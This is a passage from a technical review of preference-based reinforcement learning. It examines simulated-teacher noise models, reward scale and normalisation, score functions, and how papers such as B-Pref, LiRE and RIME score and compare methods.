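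Choi and colleagues tested this offline on Meta-World arm tasks, using their own dataset (described in a later section) and 25-step segments that can earn up to 250 points. Their simulated teacher labels two segments as tied when their returns differ by less than 12.5. They say this matches B-Pref's threshold for a policy with an average return of 5, which is true only if 5 is the reward per step ($25 \times 5 \times 0.1 = 12.5$). Their threshold stays fixed, unlike B-Pref's.

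At this threshold and with 500 questions, LiRE succeeded 67% of the time on a task of pressing a button from above. The same kind of reward network trained on independently drawn pairs succeeded 37% of the time. Choi and colleagues then varied the threshold. Smaller values made LiRE better, and at 25 its lead on this task largely disappeared. A threshold of 25 is not extreme, since B-Pref's rule would set exactly that for a perfect agent earning 10 points a step. The 30-point lead therefore depends heavily on how finely the teacher distinguishes, which the experimenter decides. (LiRE also led on this task with 200 labels from one of its authors, so a person's answers can be fine enough.)

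Choi and colleagues attribute the effect to lost information. A coarser teacher produces more ties, which provide less information about how strongly one segment is preferred to another.

Another possible cause is LiRE's assumption that if $A$ ties with $B$ and $B$ ties with $C$, then $A$ ties with $C$. This can be false for a teacher with a threshold, even one that makes no mistakes. With a threshold of 12.5, segments worth 100 and 110 tie, and so do segments worth 110 and 120, but the teacher would prefer 120 to 100. LiRE can put all three into one group and train on a tie between 100 and 120. With a threshold of 25, the same can happen to segments worth 100 and 140. The baseline avoids this problem because it trains only on answers the teacher gave.

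### Mistakes at a fixed rate

B-Pref's appendix gives the Mistake teacher an error rate of 0. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the settings Lee and colleagues published with their code give 0.1. But the code's default is 0, so an experimenter who forgets to set the rate gets the Oracle teacher instead.

The same flip rate can corrupt different shares of the labels in different papers. In their noise experiments, Choi and colleagues flip preferences with probability $p$ and, with the same probability, turn ties into a preference for a random side. B-Pref flips preferences but never changes ties. If 40% of a teacher's answers are ties, a 10% flip rate corrupts 10% of the labels under Choi and colleagues' rule and 6% under B-Pref's.

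Flips at a fixed rate also fit the learner's model badly. A teacher that flips one answer in ten produces a 90:10 split of answers for every pair, close or not. To match that split, the Bradley–Terry model needs a learned gap of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ between the two segments. With three segments ranked $A$, $B$, $C$, the gaps from $A$ to $B$, from $B$ to $C$ and from $A$ to $C$ would all have to be 2.2, but the first two add up to 4.4, so no reward function can fit all three. The model can reproduce Stoc's errors exactly (with no discount), using a reward equal to $\beta$ times the true one.

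### Mistakes that depend on the pair

People probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, for instance when two clips look alike. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das compare uniform flips with eight kinds of error that concentrate on particular pairs:

- Distance flips the pairs whose states and actions are most alike.
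- VAE does the same after a neural network has compressed each segment into a shorter description.
- Magnitude targets pairs that differ greatly in a physical quantity, such as the torque at the joints.
- Uncertainty flips the pairs whose learned returns are closest.
- Three hybrids combine Uncertainty with Distance, VAE or Magnitude.
- Adversarial flips the pairs on which a filter for wrong labels is least likely to notice.

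The filter is part of RIME, which Cheng, Xiong and colleagues designed for noisy preferences (*RIME*, 2024). It measures how far each label diverges from the reward network's prediction, accepts labels with a low divergence and reverses those with a very high one. For a plain preference, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the label. It is 0.05 for a probability of 95% and 3.0 for 5%. When the network is undecided, which is where uncertainty errors occur, the divergence is 0.69 whether the label is right or wrong, so the filter has little basis for telling them apart.

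Li and colleagues ran RIME on Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% wrong labels, five times per setting. RIME's final return was lower with pair-dependent errors than with the same rate of uniform flips in 65 of 96 comparisons, including 30 of 32 on HalfCheetah and 24 of 32 on Quadruped, but only 11 of 32 on Walker. The largest drops came on HalfCheetah with 40% errors, where RIME's return was 309 with uniform flips, 2 with Uncertainty and almost zero with the Distance hybrid. Magnitude was often easier for RIME than uniform flips. Li and colleagues suggest that the filter can learn to recognise mislabelled segments by their large torques.

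Many of the individual differences are weak evidence. On Quadruped with 10% errors, the return was 575 with uniform flips and 443 with Distance, a difference of 132 with a standard error of about 135. Li and colleagues also tried several weightings of the Magnitude hybrid's two parts and report the "optimum" one for each setting, which apparently means the most damaging. Picking the lowest of several noisy averages makes an error type look harmful even if the weighting has no effect.

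Errors on similar segments often did more damage than uniform flips. Across the three tasks above and three Meta-World tasks, RIME did worse with Distance than with uniform flips in 18 of 24 settings, and PEBBLE, which has no filter, did worse in 7 of 12. Confusing two segments of nearly equal value should hardly change the learned reward, but segments that look alike can still differ in value, which may partly explain these results. In a soccer task, for example, two images can be almost the same although the ball is in the goal in only one of them.

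Li and colleagues also used vision-language models, which answer questions about images, as teachers. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model got 46% of its labels wrong, mostly on pairs with similar pole angles. The agent trained on these labels had a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent trained with uniform flips at the same rate. With two larger models, which got 7% and 1% of their labels wrong, uniform flips gave the better agents, but Li and colleagues ran these models only once.

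### Does the ranking of methods change?

To see whether RIME's filter still helps, Li and colleagues compared RIME with three methods that have no defence against wrong labels: PEBBLE; SURF, which adds labels generated by its own reward model; and RUNE, which explores where its reward networks disagree. They state that RIME was not consistently the best in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. The final returns in their tables give lower figures of 81%, 50% and 28%. The table below splits these cases by type of error (the comparison leaves out Adversarial).

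| Task | Uniform flips: another method beat RIME | Pair-dependent errors: another method beat RIME |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 of 4 settings | 24 of 28 settings |
| Walker | 3 of 4 | 13 of 28 |
| Quadruped | 1 of 4 | 8 of 28 |
| All three | 6 of 12 | 45 of 84 |

RIME lost its lead about as often with uniform flips, which it was designed to handle, as with pair-dependent errors. The choice of task seems to matter more than the type of error. Losing the lead is also a weak sign of failure, since only one of three rivals has to beat RIME. It still had the highest return in 45 of the 96 settings, more than any rival.

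In some cases, the type of error does seem to change which method scores higher. On HalfCheetah with 40% wrong labels, RIME scored 309 to PEBBLE's 234 under uniform flips, but 0 to PEBBLE's 280 under the Distance hybrid. The first difference is about one standard error and the second about three, so RIME's deficit under the Distance hybrid is much better established than its lead under uniform flips. RIME is the only method in the comparison built to resist wrong labels, so the experiment cannot show whether the type of error would change the ranking among such methods.

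## The scale and zero point of the learned reward

The teacher's labels affect the agent only through the learned reward, but many reward functions fit the same labels equally or almost equally well. Which one the agent is trained on depends on implementation details that papers often leave to an appendix.

### What comparisons leave open

Suppose the reward network adds a constant $b$ to the reward of every step. The learned return of a segment with $H$ steps rises by $Hb$, so for two segments of equal length

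$$\big(\hat{R}(A) + Hb\big) - \big(\hat{R}(B) + Hb\big) = \hat{R}(A) - \hat{R}(B).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only this difference, so the preference probabilities and the loss stay the same. Such comparisons cannot determine $b$, however many there are. Comparisons between segments of different lengths could, because the constant changes the difference by $b(H_A - H_B)$, but B-Pref includes none.

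Multiplying the learned reward by $c$ does change the probabilities, but if the labels contain no errors, the loss doesn't determine a scale. For a pair that the network ranks correctly with a learned gap of $d$, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-d})$, which is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.13 at 2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. Once the network ranks every pair correctly, increasing $c$ always lowers the loss further, so no finite $c$ minimizes it.

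Wrong labels limit this growth because, when the network ranks a pair against its label, the loss rises with the gap between the segments' predicted returns. A 90:10 split of answers, such as Mistake's, holds the gap at about 2.2, and with Stoc the learned scale reflects the teacher's $\beta$. Ties also limit the growth, unless the network gives the tied segments exactly equal returns. Oracle labels have no significant errors or ties, so something else has to stop the growth.

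One candidate for what sets the scale is the length of training. The slope of the loss shrinks towards zero as the gap widens. If gradient descent acted directly on the gap of a single pair, the gap would eventually grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, adding about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in training. Another candidate is regularisation, a penalty on large network weights. Christiano and colleagues set aside a fraction $1/e$ of the labels (37%) for validation and adjust the penalty to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A third candidate is a hard limit on the network's output.

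Assumptions about human error also affect the scale. Christiano and colleagues assume that the person answers at random 10% of the time, so their model's probability is $0.9P + 0.05$, which never exceeds 0.95. The label softening that Lee and colleagues tried in B-Pref is meant to follow this idea, but it changes the labels instead of the model. With the softened label, the loss on a pair is lowest at $P = 0.95$, a gap of $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$, which fixes the scale. With the softened model and an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling toward about 0.05 as the gap grows, so the scale is not fixed.

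### Why the scale matters to the agent

The scale of the learned reward can affect training, even though multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. The algorithms that search for this policy contain other quantities measured in the same units as the reward, and those quantities don't scale with it.

The clearest case is soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm inside PEBBLE. It maximises reward plus a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random the policy's choice of action is:

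$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big( \hat{r}(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \Big)\right].$$

The constant $\alpha$, called the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. If the learned reward is multiplied by $c$, each term becomes

$$c\,\hat{r} + \alpha \mathcal{H} = c\left(\hat{r} + \frac{\alpha}{c}\,\mathcal{H}\right),$$

and since the factor in front makes no difference to which policy is best, the agent behaves as if the reward were unchanged and the temperature had been divided by $c$.

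Suppose a state has only two actions, and the expected return $Q$, including later entropy bonuses, is 0.1 higher for one than for the other. The best policy under the SAC objective picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, it picks the better action 73% of the time. If scaling the reward makes the difference in $Q$ ten times larger, this rises to more than 99.99%, and if scaling makes the difference ten times smaller, it falls to 52%. So when the temperature is fixed and longer training widens the gaps between the reward network's outputs, the agent explores less, even though nobody chose to reduce exploration.

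Many implementations of SAC avoid this by tuning the temperature automatically. The experimenter sets a target for the average entropy, and the program raises $\alpha$ when the policy's entropy is below the target and lowers it when the entropy is above. If the reward is multiplied by $c$, the temperature settles at $c$ times its old value, which restores the balance between reward and bonus. (B-Pref lists 0.1 as PEBBLE's "initial" temperature, which suggests that PEBBLE tunes it automatically.) But the temperature takes time to adjust, and the learned reward changes again at every refit.

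Tuning the temperature also doesn't correct for the effect of scale on other parts of the algorithm. The agent's critic, a network that estimates future returns, must still output values $c$ times as large, which can change how well a given learning rate works. PrefPPO, one of B-Pref's two baselines, is less affected by scale because its entropy bonus is zero, so it has no trade-off between reward and entropy. But it also trains a network to estimate returns, so it can have the same problem with the learning rate.

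Normalisation inside the reinforcement learner is meant to remove this dependence. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) tested whether it makes PPO easier to tune, using more than 4.3 million training runs on simulated bodies. They measured sensitivity as the difference between the average score with settings tuned separately for each environment and the average score with the single best setting for all environments. The forms of normalisation that raised PPO's tuned performance also raised its sensitivity, and the others made little difference to performance. These agents trained on fixed ground-truth rewards. A learned reward whose scale drifts during training is presumably harder to handle, so there is little reason to expect normalisation in the learner to make the reward's scale irrelevant.

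### When a constant changes the best policy

If every episode lasts the same number of steps, as in the B-Pref tasks, adding a constant $b$ to each reward changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. This fails when the agent's behaviour determines when the episode ends.

Suppose a robot has to leave a room, and the episode ends when it reaches the door or after 100 steps. The learned reward is −0.2 for a step towards the door and −0.5 for a step of wandering about. The robot can either walk straight to the door in 10 steps or wander until time runs out. Now add 1 to every reward:

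| | Reward per step | Finish in 10 steps | Wander for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original learned reward | −0.2 or −0.5 | −2 | −50 |
| After adding 1 a step | 0.8 or 0.5 | 8 | 50 |

The robot should finish under the original reward and wander under the shifted one, yet the two rewards fit the labels equally well. A five-step segment of walking towards the door beats five steps of wandering by 1.5 points under both, so the model gives the walking segment the same 82% probability of being preferred. In general, delaying is better when $b$ exceeds the advantage of finishing divided by the number of extra steps, which here is $48/90 \approx 0.53$. Discounting future rewards by 1% a step shrinks the totals but doesn't change which behaviour is better under either reward.

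A downward shift in the reward can instead make the agent end episodes early. If falling over ends the episode and every step of clumsy walking has a negative reward, the agent does best to fall immediately.

One repair is to continue every episode to the full 100 steps, with the robot standing in a "finished" state that has a reward of its own. The constant then applies to all 100 steps of both options. If the finished state originally earns 0, adding 1 gives totals of 98 for finishing and 50 for wandering, and the difference is 48 points, as before. The teacher would also have to compare segments that contain the finished state, because otherwise the labels say nothing about its reward. (Christiano and colleagues modified their robot tasks so that the environment itself would not give away information about the goal, a separate problem with episode endings that a later section takes up.)

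### Bounds, standardisation and rescaling

PEBBLE and B-Pref limit the learned reward by ending each reward network with a tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The agent receives the average output of three such networks. The reward's scale and zero point can still vary within that range. A 50-step segment can have a learned return anywhere from −50 to 50, so two segments can differ by up to 100, far more than the Bradley–Terry model needs to fit a label almost perfectly.

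The bound also compresses differences between rewards near its ends. Raw outputs of 0 and 1 become 0 and 0.76, while 2 and 3 become 0.96 and 0.995. Two good states can therefore get almost the same reward even though their raw outputs differ as much as those of two mediocre states. Lee and colleagues plotted learned and ground-truth rewards along the behaviour of trained agents in all four B-Pref tasks, and described them as reasonably well aligned apart from the scale.

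Christiano and colleagues standardise the learned rewards, shifting them to an average of zero and dividing them to get a constant standard deviation. They explain that the preferences do not determine the rewards' zero point. With a standard deviation of 1, rewards of 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Rewards of 20, 40 and 60 give the same result, as do 102, 104 and 106, so standardising removes the effect of adding a constant or changing the scale.

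They also normalise each network separately before averaging, which matters when the networks differ in scale. Suppose one network gives states X and Y rewards of 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 1 and 3. The plain average favours Y by 1.55 to 0.65, only because the second network uses larger numbers. If each network's two rewards are standardised first, X and Y are equal. Applying tanh to the original outputs instead leaves Y slightly ahead, 0.55 to 0.53.

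Standardisation also has drawbacks. If the average comes from the agent's recent behaviour, a step of walking that earned a positive reward halfway through training may earn nothing once all the agent's steps are that good. When behaviour becomes more uniform, the standard deviation shrinks, and dividing by it magnifies the remaining differences. If the standard deviation falls to a tenth of its earlier value, the same difference between two steps counts ten times as much relative to a fixed entropy bonus. Christiano and colleagues report that they adjusted only one setting of the reinforcement learner, the entropy bonus in TRPO, the algorithm they used on the robot tasks. They adjusted it because a changing reward could leave the agent exploring too little.

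In the offline setting, rewards can be normalised over a fixed dataset. Choi and colleagues, who proposed the ranked-list method LiRE, rescale the learned rewards of all recorded steps so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. They do the same to the ground-truth reward when they train their reference agent. This too removes any added constant and any change of scale, but a single extreme value can compress the rest into a narrow range. For example, rewards of 2, 4 and 6 become 0, 0.5 and 1, but if another step in the dataset has a learned reward of 20, they become 0, 0.11 and 0.22.

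The reward range also affects the offline learner. Implicit Q-Learning, the algorithm in these experiments, imitates each recorded action with a weight of $\exp(3A)$ at Choi and colleagues' setting. Here $A$ is an estimate of how much better the action is than usual. An action with an advantage of 0.5 gets a weight of 4.5. If the rewards had run from 0 to 10, the same action would have had an advantage of 5 and a weight of about 3.3 million, before any cap in the code. The learner would then imitate only a handful of actions.

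Some methods can't use this rescaling because they don't produce separate rewards. Inverse Preference Learning, one of the methods compared with LiRE, learns a policy without a reward network, so it has no reward output to bound or rescale. Instead, it uses a regularisation term to limit the size of the rewards implied by its value estimates. Choi and colleagues set the strength of this term to 0.0003. Comparing Inverse Preference Learning with a two-stage method therefore also compares two ways of handling reward scale.

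In tasks where episodes can end early, how the learned reward is normalised can decide the outcome by itself. Rescaling it to the range from 0 to 1 means that no step has a negative reward, so an agent that can fall over has an incentive to stay upright regardless of the preference labels. Standardising makes worse-than-average steps negative, so an agent stuck in bad behaviour may get a higher return by ending the episode. An experimenter could easily mistake the resulting difference for an effect of the reward-learning method.

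### A direct comparison of normalisation schemes

Few papers test several treatments side by side. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) did so in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* because scale caused them particular trouble. Their method learns one reward network for many users with different tastes. It infers a short code for each user from a few of their answers and feeds the code to the network along with the state. They found that different codes produced rewards of very different scales, which makes it hard to train a single policy for all users.

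Their illustration of the problem is two states with rewards of 100 and 50, or alternatively 50 and 0, which have the same likelihood. This example shifts the zero point rather than changing the scale. Changing the scale, say from 100 and 50 to 10 and 5, does affect the likelihood, but only slightly, raising the loss from practically zero to 0.007. In practice, a network can drift about as freely where the loss is nearly flat as where it is exactly flat.

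They compared four treatments on a maze task, in which the agent has to reach the goal that a particular user prefers:

- no normalisation;
- dividing each user's rewards by that user's average reward over a sample of states;
- dividing all rewards by the highest reward for any user;
- replacing a state's reward with the average probability that the user prefers this state to other states in the data.

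The last one gave the highest success rate. The first and third did reasonably well, and the second failed badly. Poddar and colleagues chart these results and attribute the failure to biased reward estimates.

The arbitrary zero point may explain that failure. Suppose a user's learned rewards for three states are −1, 0 and 1.3. Their average is 0.1, and dividing by it gives −10, 0 and 13. If the last reward is 0.7 instead, the average is −0.1, and dividing gives 10, 0 and −7, so the worst state now has the highest reward. Dividing without first fixing the zero point can therefore magnify the rewards enormously or reverse their order. Dividing by the highest reward carries a similar risk if that reward is negative. This method also seems to use one divisor for all users, in which case it cannot even out the differences between them.

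The winning scheme always gives values between 0 and 1. Adding a constant to the learned reward doesn't change these values, and rescaling it changes them only slightly. For states with learned rewards of 2, 4 and 6, each compared with all three, the scheme gives 0.21, 0.50 and 0.79. If the learned rewards are ten times larger, it gives 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83.

However, it turns rewards into something close to ranks, which can change the best policy. For example, if three states have learned rewards of 0, 90 and 100, these become 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83. Under the original rewards, staying in the second state earns 90 a step, while alternating between the first and the third earns 50 on average. Under the new ones, both earn 0.50. That may not matter in a maze where the agent only has to reach one goal, but it could matter for walking, where the agent trades off many intermediate states.

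### Changing the score function

All the treatments so far keep the exponential in the Bradley–Terry model. The general form of the model has a *score function* $\phi$ in its place:

$$P[A \succ B] = \frac{\phi(\hat{R}(A))}{\phi(\hat{R}(A)) + \phi(\hat{R}(B))}.$$

Choi and colleagues use $\phi(x) = x$ in LiRE, which reverses the effects of scaling and shifting. Multiplying both returns by the same number now leaves the probability unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. Returns must also be positive, so LiRE passes the network's raw output $f$ through $1 + \tanh(f)$ to get a reward between 0 and 2 for each step.

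With the linear function, the network has to do much more to fit the preferences. Learned returns for 25-step segments can range from 0 to 50. If two segments have returns of 30 and 20, the exponential model gives the better one a probability of 99.995%, which leaves almost no error for training to correct. The linear model gives it 60%, and would give it 90% only if its return were nine times the other, for example 45 and 5.

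The shape of the learned reward changes as a result. Suppose four segments are ranked from worst to best and the model should give each a 90% chance of beating the one below. The exponential model spaces their returns 2.2 apart. Under the linear model, the returns must be in the proportions 1, 9, 81 and 729, though the tanh bound would limit such ratios in practice. After rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, the exponential returns are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the linear returns are 0, 0.01, 0.11 and 1. Normalisation changes only the scale and zero point, so it can't remove this difference.

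Choi and colleagues describe the linear choice as equivalent to taking the exponential of the reward that the usual exponential model would learn. This is right for whole segments but only approximate for single steps, because the exponential of a sum is a product, and a network that adds up step rewards cannot generally reproduce that product. Choi and colleagues suggest that agents benefit from the larger differences in reward among good behaviours. Another possible explanation is that the exponential model stops learning too early. A difference of 0.2 per step adds up to 5 over 25 steps, which is enough for a predicted preference probability of 99.3%.

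### Score function or ranked lists?

LiRE differs from the standard method in its score function and in its ranked lists, so its lead over other methods could come from either. Choi and colleagues tested all four combinations on eight Meta-World tasks with 500 comparisons and six runs each. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Task | Exponential, no lists | Exponential, lists | Linear, no lists | Linear, lists (LiRE) |
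|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button-press-topdown | 9.6 | 12.9 | 36.9 | 67.2 |
| Box-close | 10.3 | 22.7 | 11.3 | 51.5 |
| Dial-turn | 50.2 | 65.9 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Sweep | 79.8 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 77.5 |
| Button-press-topdown-wall | 0.1 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 79.1 |
| Sweep-into | 24.8 | 24.9 | 49.7 | 49.1 |
| Drawer-open | 98.1 | 98.7 | 97.2 | 99.4 |
| Lever-pull | 50.5 | 57.9 | 70.2 | 95.7 |
| Average | 40.4 | 45.9 | 53.7 | 74.8 |

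On average, the linear score function alone adds 13 points and the lists alone add 5. Together they add 34, so about 16 points appear only when both are present. Their contributions vary greatly by task. The score function accounts for the whole gain on sweep-into and nearly all of it on dial-turn. On box-close, the score function alone has no measurable effect, and LiRE's gain requires the lists.

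The gain from the score function alone is more certain on dial-turn than on lever-pull. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over six runs, the gain is about 4.5 standard errors on dial-turn and about 2.4 on lever-pull.

The advantage of the linear function also shrinks when the reward network is trained for longer. Choi and colleagues normally train it for 300 epochs, or passes over the labelled pairs. When they trained it for 5,000, ranked lists with the exponential function rose from 45.9% to 74.6% on average, and LiRE rose from 74.8% to 81.0%, so the linear function's lead fell from 29 points to 6. (They report identical figures for LiRE on the two button tasks at 5,000 epochs, possibly a copying error.) They did not report the linear function without lists at 5,000 epochs, so we can't tell how much of its 13-point gain would remain.

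The number of epochs also complicates the comparison between lists and independent pairs. The network processes 512 pairs at a time, so 500 independent pairs give one update per epoch. The lists turn 500 answers into about 5,700 pairs, which give roughly 11 updates per epoch. If the code defines an epoch in the usual way, the networks with lists had about eleven times as much training for the same number of epochs. The exponential network without lists averaged 56.7% when trained for 5,000 epochs. With lists, it reached only 45.9%, but that was after 300 epochs and somewhat fewer updates.

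The best score function also differs between methods. Choi and colleagues tried the linear function with several competing methods on four of the tasks. It did not help Kim and colleagues' Preference Transformer or a method that learns a policy directly from preferences. On lever-pull, SeqRank, which builds shorter ranked lists, beat the full lists by 97% to 58% with the exponential function but lost by 74% to 96% with the linear one.

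LiRE's average lead over the best rival on these four tasks falls from 20 points in the main comparison to about 4 when each method uses whichever function suits it better. The smaller figure is somewhat unfair to LiRE, because picking the best of many noisy rival scores favours the rivals. Some rival scores are also hard to reconcile. OPRL, which chooses questions on which its reward networks disagree, scored 55% on lever-pull in the main comparison and 96% in this one, although it used the exponential function and 500 preference comparisons both times.

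In the button-pressing test with 200 human labels per method, lists contributed far more than the score function, the reverse of the average with simulated labels. Without lists, changing from the exponential to the linear function raised the success rate only from 38% to 43%, with a large spread between runs. Adding lists under the exponential function raised it from 38% to 78%, and LiRE reached 91%. These results come from one person and one task.

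## How results are scored and averaged

Each training run produces a learning curve, which records the agent's ground-truth return at regular intervals. To compare methods, the experimenter has to reduce these curves to one number per method.

### The reference agent in the denominator

B-Pref's normalised return divides the agent's average return by that of a reference agent trained on the ground-truth reward. Lee and colleagues report it once the learning curves have levelled off. Multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the score unchanged, because both averages change by the same factor. But the score does depend on how well the reference agent performs, which varies with its algorithm, tuning and training length. Suppose an agent trained on preferences averages 630, and SAC trained on the ground-truth reward reaches 700 after 500,000 steps and 950 after a million. The normalised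 return is then 0.90 or 0.66, depending on when the experimenter stopped the reference run. Poor tuning of the reference agent also inflates the score. Lee and colleagues gave their reference agents PEBBLE's exploration phase, so a laboratory that skips this step may get a different denominator even with the same algorithm.

If all the methods in a comparison share one reference agent, these choices change every score by the same factor and don't change the ranking. They matter when a reader compares scores across papers, or when the methods in one table have different reference agents.

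The ratio also depends on the task's zero point. An agent that earns 400 scores 0.50 against a reference that earns 800. If the experimenter adds 1 to the reward at each of an episode's 1,000 steps, the same agents earn 1,400 and 1,800, and the score rises to 0.78. With negative returns, a higher score can mean a worse agent. An agent that earns −200 scores 2.0 against a reference that earns −100. Subtracting a random policy's return from both returns before dividing removes the dependence on the zero point.

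### Averaging the ratio over training

Other papers use the same name for a different quantity. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compare simulated with human labels on three walker tasks in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), and they average the ratio over the whole of training. If $R_t$ is the agent's return at point $t$ and $R^*_t$ is the reference agent's return at the same point, the score is

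$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{R_t}{R^*_t}.$$

Suppose an agent earns returns of 20 and then 400, while a reference agent earns 10 and then 800. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, so the score is their average, 1.25, and the agent seems to beat the reference. But the totals are 420 and 810, a ratio of 0.52, and by the end the agent earns half as much as the reference. Its early lead of 10 counts for more than its later deficit of 400 because the early denominator is so small.

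Early ratios can look good because neither agent has learned much. On the running task, an agent trained with simulated labels had a ratio of 0.96 after one round of feedback and 20,000 more steps, but 0.53 over the full 500,000 steps.

The choice of averaging window also matters when the ratio itself causes no problems. On Walker-walk with simulated labels, Metcalf and colleagues report a score of 0.54 up to the last labels at step 190,000, 0.91 after that, and 0.77 overall. B-Pref's rule would give the same agent about 0.9. Averaging over training is a reasonable way to reward fast learning, but the result isn't comparable to a score taken at convergence.

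Some published values are hard to interpret. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, an earlier paper from the same group, uses the same average. With 2,000 labels on Quadruped-walk, one of its PrefPPO variants scores 1.0 with a perfect teacher and 1.6 with a noisy one. Worse labels are unlikely to have made a better agent. A few points where the reference agent earned very little could explain the 1.6.

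### Does PrefPPO beat PEBBLE on Walker-walk?

B-Pref reports that PEBBLE outperforms PrefPPO in most environments. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* uses B-Pref's code, but in its full results PrefPPO scores 1.0 and PEBBLE 0.85 on Walker-walk with 1,000 labels from the Oracle teacher. PrefPPO also scores higher there with the other five teachers.

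The two papers may not contradict each other, since "most" allows an exception and Lee and colleagues show their Walker results only as plots. Lee and colleagues also score at convergence, while the later paper averages over training. But the most likely explanation for the apparent disagreement is that the two methods have different reference agents.

Lee and colleagues trained both SAC and PPO on the ground-truth reward, but they do not state which one served as the reference for which method. The later paper has a shorter table, covering only PEBBLE and its relatives, whose caption names SAC as the reference. PEBBLE's Oracle scores for Walker-walk are the same in both tables, so SAC is also the reference for PEBBLE in the full table. The reference for PrefPPO was probably PPO, because Lee and colleagues describe PrefPPO as learning slowly and performing poorly, which would not be true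 of a method that kept pace with SAC throughout training.

If that is right, the 1.0 means PrefPPO did as well as PPO with the true reward, and the 0.85 means PEBBLE did a little worse than SAC with the true reward. Both reference agents had 500,000 steps on Walker, which is not much for an on-policy algorithm like PPO. If SAC averaged 800 over training and PPO averaged 400, PEBBLE would have earned about 680 and PrefPPO about 400, so PEBBLE would have done better despite its lower score.

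The table below gives the Oracle scores on Walker-walk for each feedback budget. The last column shows how weak PPO must have been for PEBBLE to have the higher raw return. (It treats the average ratio as a ratio of averages, so it is only approximate.)

| Labels | PEBBLE | PrefPPO | PEBBLE earned more if PPO's return was below this share of SAC's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 85% |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 78% |
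| 200 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 41% |

The reference agents need no labels, so the same two reference curves were presumably used to compute the ratios in all five rows. Different references can easily explain the reversal at 1,000 labels. They can explain the one at 50 labels only if PPO was very weak, so PrefPPO may really have been better there. Raw returns printed next to the ratios would show whether it was. The arm tasks show no reversal. With 20,000 labels on Button Press, PEBBLE scores 0.72 and PrefPPO 0.18.

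### Success rate or return

For the arm tasks, Lee and colleagues use the success rate, the share of attempts in which the arm completes the task as Meta-World defines it. The success rate doesn't depend on the units or zero point of the reward, and it is closer than return to what a user wants. Return can rank an agent that fails above one that succeeds. In an invented 500-step episode, an arm that hovers near the object for 5 points a step earns 2,500 points without ever finishing. Another arm earns 1 point a step for 400 steps, then completes the task and earns 10 a step, for a total of 1,400 points.

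However, the success rate only measures whether a system completes a task. In *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, Diaz (2026) compared pairs of systems task by task, using agents for software, office and text-based tasks as well as a few small reinforcement learning environments. Success rate produced ties in 74.9% of the comparisons. Counting partial progress reduced this to 49.7%, and measures that also account for how early each system made its progress reduced it to about 35%.

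One of these measures, return-paired preference, credits each level of progress to the system that reached it sooner. Suppose system A gets 30% of the available reward by step 10 and finishes at step 50, while system B gets 30% by step 20 and finishes at step 40. A gets credit for the first 30% and B for the remaining 70%, so B leads by 0.4, although they tie on success rate because both finish.

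Fewer ties are an advantage only if the extra distinctions are not noise. Diaz found statistically significant differences in 78% of system pairs with return-paired preference and 58% with success rate, and found none with either measure when comparing two sets of runs of the same system. Success rate was best at distinguishing systems on tasks of medium difficulty and lost that ability when nearly all systems failed or nearly all succeeded. In Choi and colleagues' drawer-open task, for example, all four combinations of score function and lists nearly always succeeded, so it is hard to tell from the result which one learned the better reward.

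None of Diaz's data comes from preference-based reinforcement learning. The measures also assume that reward tracks progress and that sooner is better. The hovering arm's reward does not track its progress, so an experimenter would have to define stages such as reaching, grasping and lifting instead of using Meta-World's reward directly.

Reporting speed separately from success can mislead too. In an example of Diaz's, system A completes five tasks out of five in 7.2 steps on average, and system B completes four in 7.75. A looks better on both counts, yet B was faster on four of the five tasks. B's average leaves out the task it failed, which A finished in a single step. (Diaz calls the conclusion that A is better erroneous, but a user who cares most about failures could reasonably still choose A.)

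### Checkpoints, averages and seeds

Reporting the best checkpoint of each run instead of the last one favours unstable methods. Suppose two methods have a true return of 800 at every checkpoint, and the random error of a single evaluation has a standard deviation of 50 for one and 10 for the other. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of ten evaluations averages about 877 for the first and 815 for the second. Choosing the best checkpoint also requires the ground-truth reward, which a user who has only preferences lacks. And if an agent gets worse late in training because it exploits errors in the learned reward, reporting the best checkpoint hides the problem. The last checkpoint may score unusually low by chance, so averaging the last several is usually better than reporting the best or the last one.

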